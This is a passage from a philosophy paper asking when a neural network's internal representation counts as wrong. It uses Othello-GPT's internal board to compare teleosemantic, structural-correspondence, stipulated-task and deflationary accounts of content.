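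The extension has limits. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks often failed once a game ran longer than the longest games in their training data. The activations in these longer games may be so disrupted that they no longer belong to the types of state that training shaped. A probe would still classify each square, because it produces a label for any input. But if the network no longer has the states that carried the content, the probe's mistakes aren't misrepresentations by the network.

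### Same weights, different histories

If content depends on history, two identical networks can represent different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that teleosemanticists tend to accept this for people and animals. A harmless example comes from Othello. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 turns every legal game into another legal game, with C4 becoming D3 and E4 becoming D5. Suppose one laboratory numbers the squares in the usual way, and another uses the reflected numbering on reflected games. Both laboratories then train on identical lists of numbers, so two networks that start with the same weights and train in the same way will end with the same weights. But the state that represents E4 in the first network represents D5 in the second. It would be strange to expect the weights alone to determine which square a state represents.

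It would be more troubling if the same reading were true in one network and false in the other. Suppose a network trains on official games, and then a computer fault replaces its weights with those of the network trained on the faulty program's games. Both networks now read D4 as "mine" after C4 and C3. The first network's reading doesn't have to match the official board, even though that network trained on official games, because those games don't explain its present weights. Gradient descent shaped the weights on the faulty program's games, and they keep the functions they acquired there when copied. Nanda and colleagues likewise studied a copy of the weights that Li and colleagues had published, and nobody would say that copying the file removed its contents.

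Two different games can also produce the same training lists. For example, a variant of Othello could require a player without a legal move to place a disc on any empty square instead of forfeiting the turn. Suppose one laboratory trains a network on the official game and another trains one on the variant. If both keep only games that fill the board without either player getting stuck, their training lists can be identical. Both networks are then given a list in which White has no legal move after move 41. If they use odd and even move numbers to tell whose disc is whose, both will treat the disc from move 42 as White's, which is true in the variant but false in the official game.

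On the consumer-based view, the readings in both networks helped by matching the board in play, so both networks are wrong if this list comes from the official game and right if it comes from the variant. We could instead conclude that each network's readings concern the game it was trained on, so that one network is right about the list and the other is wrong. That seems implausible, because no step of training distinguished the two networks.

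The hardest case for a historical theory is a network with no relevant history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person, whom philosophers call Swampman. Classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's thoughts have no content, at least at first. Someone could likewise fill a network with random weights and, by coincidence, get exactly those of Othello-GPT. Probes would recover the same board and edits would change the same predictions, but on a strict historical theory none of the network's readings could be right or wrong.

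According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when it first appears, but holds that it can acquire content by interacting with its surroundings and learning from success and failure. The accidental network could acquire functions in the same way if someone trained it further. Its loss would already be close to the minimum, so its weights would hardly change, but training would now be keeping them in place because they work.

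Using an accidental network doesn't give it a function if nobody trains it, since its weights stay fixed whether its predictions succeed or fail. But suppose someone generates many random networks, tests them and keeps this one because it predicts well. That person has selected it, in roughly Garson's sense, so it has at least a short history of selection. Teleosemantics would still have to deny content to a network that nobody has tested or trained, but that may be acceptable.

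Teleosemantics also creates a practical problem. A researcher who receives a file of weights can't tell from activations and edits alone whether the network's readings have content, and has to find out where the weights came from. Defenders of the theory can accept this. Many of them offer it as an account of what representation is, as chemistry gives an account of what water is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being able to recognise something doesn't make us experts on its nature.

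### Verdicts on the four divergences

If people or programs played the training games by the official rules, an internal board should match the rule board even when those games omit moves or positions that the rules allow. Training kept the internal board's readings because they matched the discs on boards produced by those rules, and the readings still represent discs in rare positions. A network trained on championship games is therefore wrong if it misrepresents E4 after an unusual sequence of moves. Giving a very low probability to a legal but unpopular move involves no error about a disc, because it concerns the network's task of matching frequencies.

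A false rule in the data changes which board the readings have to match. In games from the faulty program, representing D4 as Black's after C4 and C3 is correct. If half the games come from the faulty program and half from a correct one, the best state is evenly divided between the two owners. The later layers use this state to spread probability over the moves available on both boards, and they do best when D4 was Black's in half of the games that began this way. The state's content is then a probability, so function and the statistical standard agree here. A confident reading of D4 as White's would be a mistake about the evidence, even in a game from the correct program.

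The theories disagree when a cue coincides with the disc's owner. Neander's approach suggests that the odd-or-even network is still correct after a forfeit, because its earlier layers respond to the cue in the usual way. Millikan's and Papineau's approach implies that the network is wrong, because its later layers needed information about the disc's owner. The second verdict better fits the causal route from discs to moves, but no measurement of the network on the filtered games could confirm it.

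The colour of disc X is an idle distinction in the row where square 6 is already filled. A reading of X as "mine" can still be false there if training kept that type of state for matching X's owner in other positions, because functions belong to types of state. Similarly, the heart of a patient on a heart-lung machine keeps its function while the machine makes its work unnecessary. To test whether the type is the same, a researcher could find the direction in the activations that separates "mine" from "yours" for X when square 6 is filled, then edit along it when square 6 is empty. If the edit changes the predicted moves as a change of owner should, the network probably uses one type of state for both positions, and misreading X is an error in both. If the edit does nothing, the reading in the filled row may be a by-product with no function. Some distinctions are idle in every position, such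 as whether the first player's discs are black or white. Training on moves can't have kept any state for marking that difference, so the internal board has no content about it that could be wrong.

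## Structural accounts and what an internal board resembles

Structural accounts explain a reading's content by a likeness between the representation and what it represents, whereas teleosemantics explains it by the network's training history. On a street map, the marks for two neighbouring stations are close together because the stations are, and people can find their way with the map because it matches the city in many such respects. Some philosophers think that internal states can represent things in the same way. An internal board seems a good candidate, since researchers can lay out its readings on a grid and compare them with a real board.

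### Seven matches out of eight

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to external items that preserves relations. Suppose *f* assigns an external item to each internal state. Then *f* preserves a relation *S* among the external items if there is a relation *R* among the internal states such that

*R*(*v*, *w*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*w*)) holds.

*R* and *S* needn't be the same relation. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams gives the example of "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so firing together (*R*) mirrors being close together (*S*).

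Suppose the sample Othello game continues with C2 for Black and E3 for White. Both moves are legal under the official rules. The faulty program, which doesn't flip discs along diagonals in the A1-to-H8 direction, also accepts them. The board now has eight discs, and Black is to move.

| | C2 | C3 | C4 | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official board | Black | Black | Black | White | Black | White | White | White |
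| Program's board | Black | Black | Black | Black | Black | White | White | White |
| Internal board | mine | mine | mine | mine | mine | yours | yours | yours |

The last row shows the readings we would expect from a network trained on the program's games. Let *S* relate a square to the player who owns the disc on it. Let *R* relate a square's reading to "mine" or "yours" when the reading lies at that end of the scale between them. The mapping pairs each reading with its square, "mine" with Black and "yours" with White. The internal board then preserves seven of the eight ownership relations on the official board and all eight on the program's board.

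If a structure represented whatever it resembled most, this internal board would represent the program's board without error, and its mismatch with the official board would be irrelevant. Correlation led to the same difficulty, because if a structure always represents whatever fits it best, it can never be wrong.

The score also depends on which relations we count. For each pair of discs, we could check whether both have the same owner. Eight discs form 28 pairs, and the internal board differs from the official one on all seven pairs that include D4. The score for the same two boards is then 21 out of 28, or three quarters.

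*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats near matches differently. In its hypothetical example, a simple circuit describes a neural network almost perfectly, but the network departs from the circuit on two inputs. The paper finds it natural to say that the network misrepresents these inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help explain why it outputs the wrong label. By similar reasoning, the seven matches might show that the internal board represents the official position, with an error at D4. But the network in the paper's example produces a wrong output. A network that predicts the program's games well has made no such error in those games, and another board fits all eight of its readings.

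### Why mappings are cheap

A structural correspondence is easy to find if we can choose the relations freely. For example, we can pair any eight neurons in an untrained network with the eight squares, and define a relation that holds between a neuron and "mine" exactly when Black owns the disc on that neuron's square. The match is perfect, but we learn nothing about the network from it because we defined the relation using only the board.

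The mathematician Max Newman made this kind of objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if any relation counts, we can find a given structure in any collection with enough members, so on Russell's view we would know little more about the world than how many things it contains.

Even with the relation fixed, matches are easy to find if we can choose the mapping freely. We can pair the eight readings with the eight squares in 40,320 ways. Five readings are "mine" and three are "yours", so 5! × 3! = 720 of these pairings match the program's board perfectly. The same readings would also fit any other position with five black discs and three white ones. The official board has four discs of each colour, so some pairings match it on seven of the eight squares.

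A probe has to use the same mapping for every position, so a pairing that happened to fit one position would soon fail on others. The 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues obtained with their probes is therefore good evidence that the internal board resembles an actual board.

However, several boards can share that mapping, including the official board, the program's board, and a board we define by assigning each disc to a player according to the network's reading. That last board matches the internal board perfectly, however badly the network plays. To allow for mistakes, a structural account must exclude it or explain why matching it isn't enough.

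### Separating content from target

Robert Cummins, who also criticised causal theories of content, proposed a solution in 1996. He distinguished a representation's content from its target, which is what the representation is used to stand for on a given occasion. In his account, the representation's structure determines its content, the function of the mechanism that uses it determines its target, and an error is a mismatch between content and target.

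Last year's bus map shows last year's routes correctly. It misleads someone who uses it to plan a journey today because its target is then today's routes. Cummins's theory can explain the mistake while still holding that the map depicts last year's routes.

The internal board in the example depicts a position in which Black owns D4. When the game comes from the faulty program, that position is also its target, so the board is correct. When the same four moves come from a tournament game, the internal board depicts the same position, but its target is the official board, so it is wrong about D4. This account avoids the difficulty teleosemantics had with the tournament case, where we had to decide whether the reading concerned the actual disc or its owner under the faulty rules.

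The distinction also solves the problem of the specially defined board. If a network misses a flip on E4, its readings exactly match a position in which that flip never happened. Cummins can accept that the readings depict this position and still count them as wrong, because the later layers use them to predict a game in which the flip did happen.

But this solution relies on the target, which depends on function. A defender of the statistical standard could accept that the internal board depicts discs but deny that its target is the position in the game. Structure can't settle that dispute, so Cummins's account still needs something like the earlier arguments about what the later layers use the board for.

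### Resemblance that success depends on

Another solution is to count only resemblances that help the system succeed. According to a summary by the philosophers Lee and Calder, which Williams quotes, the system must be carrying out a task, the outcome must depend on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success must depend on how close the resemblance is. Nicholas Shea calls such a resemblance an exploited correspondence.

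Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain this dependence in causal terms. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, in which one variable causes another if, in suitable circumstances, intervening on the first would change the second. Here, the first variable is how similar the representation is to what it represents, and the second is the degree of success. The similarity is causally relevant if making a rat's internal map less like its maze would make the rat worse at finding food, and making the map more like the maze would make the rat better at it.

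Suppose a network trained on the program's games correctly reads D4 as "mine" but misreads C2 as "yours". Its readings match seven of the eight relations on the program's board and six on the official board. Correcting C2 should improve its predictions of the program's games.

Suppose a copy of the network reads C2 correctly but reads D4 as "yours". This copy matches the official board on all eight relations and the program's board on seven. Changing its reading of D4 to "mine" should also improve its predictions, although it would then match the official board less closely. In both cases, predictions improve as the network matches the program's board more closely, so the network exploits its correspondence with that board.

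Accuracy can then come in degrees, because a network's success determines which structure it represents, and the network can match that structure imperfectly. The first network represents the program's position mostly accurately, with an error on C2. Another position fits its readings perfectly, but the network's success doesn't depend on resembling that position.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that more similarity isn't always better. Maps leave out most of the terrain because a map with every detail would be slow to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts badly. An internal board may likewise be more useful if it leaves out discs that can no longer affect any move.

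### One structure or 64 detectors

Linear probes find three directions for each square, one per label, for a total of 192. These directions could belong to 64 separate detectors, each responding to the contents of one square, in which case the internal board would not be a structure.

According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that the structured representations in classical computational theories are properly called representations, but that many other states scientists call by that name are closer to receptors or links in a causal chain. If he is right and the internal board is a set of detectors, its readings have no content, so neither the rule standard nor the statistical standard applies to them.

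According to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, Morgan disputes Ramsey's distinction between structural representations and detectors, arguing that both work the same way. They reply that only a structural representation owes its usefulness to a similarity of structure. They also hold that a detector merely reacts to its input, whereas a system that uses a structural representation has some control of its own over what it does.

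Othello-GPT's internal board is similar in structure to a real board, since the effect of one reading depends on the others. In the example with eight discs, if D4 is "yours", Black can play D3, because D4 then lies between D3 and Black's disc on D5. If D5 were also "yours", the same reading of D4 would not be enough to make D3 legal. When Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once, the predicted moves still fitted the edited board, so the later layers must combine the readings in roughly the way the lines on a board require. Because the detectors work together in this way, they are hard to distinguish from a map.

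Othello-GPT does less well on control. It computes a board from the moves and uses it to predict the next one, but Millière and Buckner find no evidence that it plays out possible future moves on that board. They still regard Othello-GPT as a paradigm case of a world model in a minimal sense, meaning a structure-preserving representation that the system's success depends on. They leave open whether a world model should also support planning, or be more coherent than its collection of local rules appears to be.

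Whether the network uses the readings together seems to matter more for correctness than whether it plans. A driver who follows a map one turn at a time can still be misled by an error in it. Someone who thinks the readings are only detectors could still apply teleosemantics to each one, unless they also agree with Ramsey that detectors don't represent.

### The layout of the squares

The relations discussed so far concern who owns which disc. A board also has a fixed layout, in which E4 is next to E5 and on the same diagonal as H1. Two recent studies looked for this layout inside trained networks.

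Lee and colleagues replaced the separate probes for each square with one probe with shared parts. It learns a vector **r** for each square and a vector **f** for each label, "mine", "yours" or "empty". For each board position, it converts the network's activations into a matrix **B** and scores each combination of square and label by the product **r**ᵀ**Bf**. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. Linear probes compressed to about the same size by a standard method reached only 85%.

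The square vectors partly reproduce the board's layout. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar vectors, and roughly 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors. Some of this could come from the probe's design or from regularities in Othello positions, so they also trained the probe on artificial activations that encoded the same positions with random vectors. The variation explained was then 24%, and it was 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen contents. A good deal of the layout therefore seems to come from the network's activations.

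This is a structural correspondence, but the study doesn't establish that the network uses it. The edits changed who owned a disc but not the distances between squares. Lee and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the network uses separate square and label vectors. To test whether the network uses the correspondence, someone would have to disturb the distances between the squares' vectors while keeping every disc readable, and then see whether the predictions got worse.

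In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard describe a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its relations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and looked for a linear mapping that would turn one model's final-layer activations into another's. In one version they supplied pairs of activations from the same point in the same game, and in the other they fitted the mapping without pairs. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. For models trained on 20,000 games, the scores ranged from 69% to 93% with pairs and from 73% to 97% without them.

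High similarity between two models doesn't show that either model's internal board resembles the official one. Bart and Mistral had the highest similarity score, 97.2% on random games. Yet when trained on the same number of random games, Bart made illegal top predictions 31.7% of the time and Mistral 34.4%. The models may share an imperfect board or some other pattern in the move lists. Yuan and Søgaard also give examples, though only a few, in which the square whose vector is closest to the predicted move's is next to it on the board.

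We can't use layout to tell whether a network represents the official board or the program's board, because both have the same 64 squares in the same rows, columns and diagonals. These studies help show that networks contain a structure, but we need evidence about ownership to find out which position it represents.

### Williams's two questions

Williams discusses language models whose internal states mirror relations in the world. In some models, for example, the activations for colour words are arranged a little like the colours themselves. He points out that the likeness could be a coincidence. It could also be a side effect, if the model exploits patterns in how people use colour words and those patterns happen to mirror the colours. He asks two questions to find out whether a model exploits a correspondence.

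One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that the internal relation must affect what the model does. Neurons differ slightly in hue, and under some mapping those differences might mirror relations among things in the world, but they don't represent those relations because nothing in the brain responds to hue. By contrast, Williams describes an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which adding a certain vector to a language model's activations changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and the same vector turned "China" into "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the model uses a consistent relation between countries and their capitals.

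The other question is success relevance, or whether the correspondence helps the model do its task. A model might be sensitive to an internal relation that corresponds to many things, most of which have no bearing on its task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. That match wouldn't help the frog catch flies, so its brain doesn't represent the asteroids.

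What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still write "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. The output "Warsaw" is now a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses training history to decide which task the model has, as Shea does with task functions, so "Warsaw" is the right output for a model trained only to predict text.

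For a network trained only on moves, success also means fitting the training games. If the World Othello Federation changed a rule and players ignored the change, Othello-GPT would still succeed at its task.

Knowing a model's task doesn't tell us which correspondence the model exploits. As Williams points out, a text predictor might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write. To imitate someone who knows little geography, it could start from the correct capital and adjust its answer. It might instead rely only on which words appear together.

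He proposes intervening on the model to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers would adjust the activations at some layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the patterns of words more closely. The model exploits whichever correspondence affects its success more when adjusted. The two can be tested separately because the structures differ in places. For example, people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

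Williams finds a partial precedent in work by Chen and colleagues, who edited two language models' internal estimates of where cities are. Moving an estimate away from a city's true location made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little. But Chen and colleagues tested only one correspondence, and they scored the answers by actual geography even though the models were trained only to predict text. The Othello editing experiments by Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues have similar limits. They all scored predictions by the legal moves on the edited board, and none compared that board with a rival board.

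### The test for an internal board

For Othello, the two structures could be the official board and the faulty program's board. Researchers would train a network on the program's games and collect positions where the boards differ and allow different moves. They would edit the readings towards one board or the other at layers where edits are known to affect the predictions. The score would be the average loss on the program's next moves, since those are the moves the network learned to predict.

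In the position with eight discs, Black can play F2, F3, F4, F5 or F6 on the program's board. On the official board, D3 is legal instead of F2. The table assumes that the network predicts from its internal board and gives equal probability to each move it treats as legal. The one exception is that it still gives F2 a probability of 0.001 after the edit.

| Reading of D4 | Match with official board | Match with program's board | Moves predicted | Average loss |
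|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 | 1.61 |
| yours | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | D3, F3, F4, F5, F6 | 2.67 |

The loss rises because the program still plays F2 a fifth of the time, and each F2 now has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.91. Matching the official board more closely has made the network less successful, so the network exploits its correspondence with the program's board.

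A real network might instead have an internal board that follows the official rules, with later layers that compensate for the faulty program. Editing D4 towards the program's board would then increase the loss. On a structural account, that would be evidence that the network represents the official position, even though the program that generated its games never used that position.

Researchers can do little to strengthen the correspondence that a well-trained network exploits. Williams allows for the reverse test, in which weakening that correspondence should hurt the network's performance more than weakening the rival one. Researchers could also try strengthening each correspondence in a copy of the network saved partway through training, when neither is close to perfect.

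Another problem is that any edit to D4 strengthens one match and weakens the other, so researchers would have to combine edits to change only one score. Changing both D4 and C2 to "yours" in the example's internal board would keep its match with the official board at seven out of eight but lower its match with the program's board from eight to six. Because some squares affect the predictions more than others, researchers would need to test many such combinations across many positions. They could also make edits of the same size in random directions to measure how much damage comes from disturbing the activations at all.

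### When the two structures coincide

Williams notes that his test works only if the two structures don't correspond perfectly. For the original Othello-GPT they do, because the program that generated the games followed the official rules. The program's board is the same as the official board, so any edit changes both scores by the same amount.

The test also fails for a network trained on games without forfeits. In those games, the board with the real owners is the same as the one we get by assuming that turns always alternate. No edit can bring the internal board closer to one than to the other, so the loss on those games gives no reason to prefer either.

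The boards differ after a forfeit, and researchers could edit the readings there, but the training games contain no moves after a forfeit with which to score the result. The real owners would give better predictions of moves from ordinary Othello, while strict alternation would give better predictions of moves from the variant in which a stuck player places a disc on any empty square. The result would therefore depend on which game researchers chose for the scoring, which is what the test was supposed to help decide.

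A more general rival account could hold that the internal board mirrors patterns of future moves rather than discs. Under random play, boards and these patterns correspond one to one, apart from differences between boards that never affect which moves are legal. An edit to the network's internal state that improves the match with one will therefore usually improve the match with the other. But similar boards can have very different patterns of future moves, because changing one disc may alter most of the legal moves or none. Researchers could check whether distances between internal states follow the number of differing discs or the difference in future moves. Without edits, this check would establish only a resemblance.

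### The four divergences on a structural account

When training games omit legal moves or positions, the network's success still depends on matching the board on which people or programs played, which is the official board. An internal board that fails after random detours is right in some positions and wrong in others, and we can count the squares it gets wrong. But the test supports the official board as the standard only for positions in the training games, because a rival standard that agrees with the official board there and with the network's own readings everywhere else would explain the same success. Cummins's distinction helps to exclude this rival, provided that the later layers have the function of predicting whichever game they receive, since the target in an unfamiliar position is then still the position in that game.

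A false rule in the data makes the two boards differ within the training games, so the test can distinguish between them. If the test supports the program's board, reading D4 as Black's is correct in the program's games. In a tournament game with the same moves, the internal board has the same content but a different target, so it is wrong about one disc in eight.

When a cue coincides with the real position in training, the structural account can't settle by itself whether the internal board is wrong. After a forfeit, the internal board resembles the strictly alternating board more closely than the real one, but resemblance alone doesn't fix content, and the test can't show which of the two boards the network exploited in training. We can call the internal board wrong if its target is the real position, but that conclusion depends on the function of the later layers and so comes from teleosemantics.

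Whether misreading an idle distinction counts as an error depends on how broadly we define the correspondence. In the row where square 6 is already filled, no prediction depends on the colour of disc X, so the network doesn't exploit a match there. But if it uses the same relation between readings and owners in other positions, misreading X is a harmless error, like a misplaced fountain on a map that drivers use only for its roads. Swapping black and white throughout the game, however, preserves every relation between the discs and the player to move. The two versions have the same structure, so structural accounts give no basis for claiming that the internal board represents one and not the other.

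## Designers' purposes and researchers' choices as sources of the standard

When a network's training and structure fit two games equally well, its designers may still have wanted a model of only one of them. A clock is slow when it falls behind local time. We know that local time is the standard without studying the gears, because someone made the clock to tell the time and its owner uses it for that. Similarly, if a designer wants a model of official Othello, perhaps the official rules are the standard for the network's internal board.

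### What the designer wanted

An artefact function is one that a thing has because of its maker's or user's purpose. Suppose a designer wants a model of official Othello but trains a network on the faulty program's games without noticing the fault. After C4 and C3, the network represents D4 as Black's and assigns probability to the illegal moves B2 and F6. The designer would call this a mistake and replace the training games. Similarly, a clock with a badly cut gear shows the wrong time, even though its hands move exactly as that gear makes them.

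But unlike the hands of a clock, the activations for D4 have no maker who decides what they should indicate. The designer wants the network to predict legal moves, and the internal board matters to that purpose only because later layers use it. If those layers use the reading of D4 to work out which moves enclose discs, the reading has to match the official board for the moves to be legal. If they compensated for a wrong reading, the moves would still be legal, and the designer's purpose alone would give no reason to call the reading an error.

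A designer's purpose sets the standard only if the result does the intended job well enough to count as at least a poor version of the intended thing. Someone who tries to build a clock and ends up with a barometer hasn't built an inaccurate clock. A network trained on the faulty program's games probably meets this condition, since the two boards agree on many squares.

Suppose two designers start with the same weights and train on the same championship games in the same order, so they end up with identical networks. One wants the network to list legal moves, and the other wants it to imitate human players. Both networks will probably give a legal but unpopular move a probability close to zero. This is an error for the first designer's purpose, because the move is legal, but correct for the second's.

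The designers disagree much less about the board. Championship players choose their moves by looking at the actual discs, so a network built to imitate them needs the official board as much as one built to generate legal moves. If the network represents E4 as "mine" when it belongs to the opponent, both designers have reason to call that an error.

The designers can disagree about a disc only if the players themselves use a different board. Suppose the games come from a club whose members play by the faulty program's rules. After C4 and C3, the imitator should treat D4 as Black's, because the club's players do, while the legal-move generator should treat it as White's. Both networks represent it as Black's, so the same activations are right in the imitator and wrong in the legal-move generator.

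We already accept this result for instruments. Orlandi (2026) points out in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and the context. When a storm lowers the air pressure, an altimeter lying on a table shows a higher altitude than before. That reading is wrong, but the same mechanism in the same state would be correct if it were used as a barometer.

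The mechanism responds to pressure in either case, though, and we can establish that without knowing what its owner wants. Similarly, the reading of D4 follows the club's board in both networks, whatever the designers hoped for. The designers' purposes determine whether each network does its job. Under teleosemantics, whether the reading is correct depends on what training kept it for, which is the same in both networks. The reading can therefore be right about the club's game and still disappoint a designer who wanted the official one.

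### Choosing a task or a target

Researchers can also set a standard for a network that nobody built for that purpose. Information alone doesn't provide one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person's visual states carry as much information as anyone else's, but the person reaches left for an object on the right. To call this an error, we have to consider what the person is trying to do.

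Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, supplies the goal by stipulation. Her starting point is a task, which she defines as a finite set of inputs with a measure of how good the outputs are. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- It carries information about the property, which means that a probe can read the property from it on new inputs.
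- The system uses this information for the task, so removing the information while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged makes the outputs worse by the chosen measure.
- It could misrepresent the property for some input in the task.

In one of Harding's invented examples, a language model classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. In general, a representation is incorrect if it causes later layers to process an input as if it had a property it doesn't have. Such errors usually make the output worse, but not always.

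In the earlier position with eight discs, changing the reading of D4 from "mine" to "yours" raised the average loss on the program's moves. The same edit lowers the loss from 2.67 to 1.61 if we instead score the network on random moves under the official rules. By this definition, the original reading is correct if the task is to predict the program's games, but incorrect if the task is to predict official games.

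Stipulating a task therefore lets researchers run a definite test and report how the result changes with another task, but it gives them no basis for choosing the task. The test also can't distinguish two properties that have the same value for every input in the task. If the task has no forfeits, for example, the test can't distinguish E4's real owner from its owner under strictly alternating turns. Adding forfeits makes the two distinguishable, but the verdict then depends on which game's moves the researcher uses for scoring.

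Harding stipulates the task partly to avoid the dispute over whether language models' states have meaning independently of human interpretation. She also notes that theories disagree about whether a state can be wrong when the inputs have shifted but nothing has malfunctioned, as happens to the odd-or-even network after a forfeit. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts her reliance on a chosen task for particular applications, but argues that a general account of representation should not depend on one.

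*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* stipulates a target, the dynamics of Othello, rather than a task. It lists two properties that a network might track, the legal next moves and the state of the board. The choice between them matters when a network misreads a disc that has no effect on any later move, because the network can still track the legal moves perfectly while failing to track the board. The paper also allows a model to distort its target and still be adequate for a purpose, so an inaccurate internal board is not necessarily a bad one.

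The paper connects the network to its target through "bridge principles". For Othello, these include the convention that assigns each token to a square and the rule that updates the board after each move. The token convention is the same for the official board and the faulty program's board, so any reason to favour one of them must come from the update rule. But the paper requires a system to carry out its bridge principles automatically in normal operation, without help from an outside evaluator. Othello-GPT never runs the official update rule as a separate step, although researchers run it when they replay games to label the squares.

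The official rule isn't yet part of a network trained on the faulty program's games, by that requirement. It would be if a tournament organiser connected the network to software that replayed each game under the official rules and rejected illegal moves. The complete system would then apply the official standard to its own moves, whatever the network had learned.

Under the paper's test for memorisation, a system that has learned the target's structure should give roughly the same predictions when someone changes features that don't matter. Which features matter also depends on the researcher's interests. Replacing one move history with another that leads to the same board shouldn't affect a legal-move generator's predictions, but it may properly affect those of a system that imitates players, because the earlier moves can reveal how strong a player is.

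### Egan's view of content

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that attributing content about the outside world always depends on such choices. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) distinguishes this "cognitive content" from mathematical content. One of her examples is a filter from David Marr's theory of vision that computes how sharply light intensity changes across an image. Its mathematical content is the inputs and outputs of that function. The same mechanism could compute the same function in an auditory system. A theorist describes its states as representing the edges of objects only when explaining how an animal sees. Egan calls this description a "gloss", an informal characterisation that connects the mechanism with the ability the theorist wants to explain.

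She illustrates this with a visual mechanism called Visua, whose states vary with the edges of objects. An identical mechanism on another planet, Twin Visua, has states that vary with shadows, because light behaves differently there. Tracking shadows helps animals on that planet see where things are. Separate descriptions of the two mechanisms are more useful in a textbook than a single description that says both represent "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. With the single description, readers on each planet would need an appendix explaining how edgedows help the local animals see.

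The two designers' networks are similar to Visua and Twin Visua. They compute the same function from move lists to probabilities, and the same activations can be described as "D4 is Black's on the club's board" or "D4 is Black's on the official board." On Egan's view, each description is suited to explaining a different ability, and neither is uniquely correct.

This doesn't make every description acceptable. Egan says in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that we could interpret a system's states as stock prices only if they followed the market. Her examples also start from something a system does successfully. A network trained on the faulty program's games is good at predicting those games, so the program's board is the natural choice for explaining how the network works. But someone investigating the network's illegal moves in a tournament might reasonably describe the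 same readings by the official board and call some of them mistakes.

Mistakes therefore exist only relative to a gloss. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that attributing content divides a mechanism's operations into accurate and mistaken ones. The mechanism may be computing its usual function in both cases. A network can also fail to compute its function, for instance if a hardware fault corrupts its activations, but that would be a different kind of error, which doesn't depend on the rules of Othello.

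### Whether error explains anything

Many philosophers think misrepresentation explains failure. Shea gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world. Similarly, a network in a tournament seems to choose B2 because it is wrong about D4. If "wrong" only reflects an observer's interests, the error can't help cause the move, because those interests don't affect the activations.

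Egan accepts this consequence, writing that "content doesn't causally explain anything". The activations for D4 lie at the "mine" end of the scale, so the later layers raise the probability of B2, as they learned to do in the program's games. In the tournament D4 is white, so no black disc closes the line from B2 and the move is illegal. This explains the failure without calling any state wrong. *Representation in large language models* also holds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, and so drops Harding's third criterion.

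In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan also argues that Shea's theory gives states determinate content only by relying on pragmatic considerations, and that content isn't strictly necessary for the explanations. Shea, in his replies on *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts these objections among the main challenges to his account. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends the other side and proposes principles for identifying where scientists use content as part of a theory and not just as a gloss.

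Egan's critics could point out that different networks might all choose B2 because each represents D4 as Black's, even though their activations have little else in common. This pattern is real, and describing it in terms of discs captures it better than listing activations, but that doesn't establish which board is the standard. The network makes illegal moves in the tournament because its board differs from the official one, and it has low loss on the training games because its board matches the program's. We can use both explanations without calling the representation right or wrong overall.

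Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object to Egan's separation of content from the rest of the theory. Neuroscientists find vehicles, the states that do the representing, by looking for activity that correlates with a proposed content, and then revise both together. In Othello research, changing the labels from colours to "mine" and "yours" likewise helped researchers find the vehicle.

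Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the system in purely causal terms. Answering a reader's similar objection, Egan says that scientists may start with an ability described in terms of content and then leave content out of the final explanation. This reply is easier to defend for networks than for brains. Once researchers have found the direction for D4, they can record it as a list of numbers, add it to the activations and measure the effect without using the labels that led them to it.

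### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Egan supports her view partly with the example of a frog. She thinks that whether we describe the frog's state as representing flies or small, dark, moving things depends on whether we want to explain the frog's place in its environment or how its visual system works. Orlandi replies that our inability to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Some descriptions may be better than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it works in.

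Orlandi's reply is convincing when we are missing information. Suppose a laboratory deletes its training games and keeps only the weights. Nobody may be able to find out whether the games came from the official program or the faulty one. But they did come from one of them, and on a historical theory that fact could set the standard for whether the reading of D4 was correct, even if nobody can discover it.

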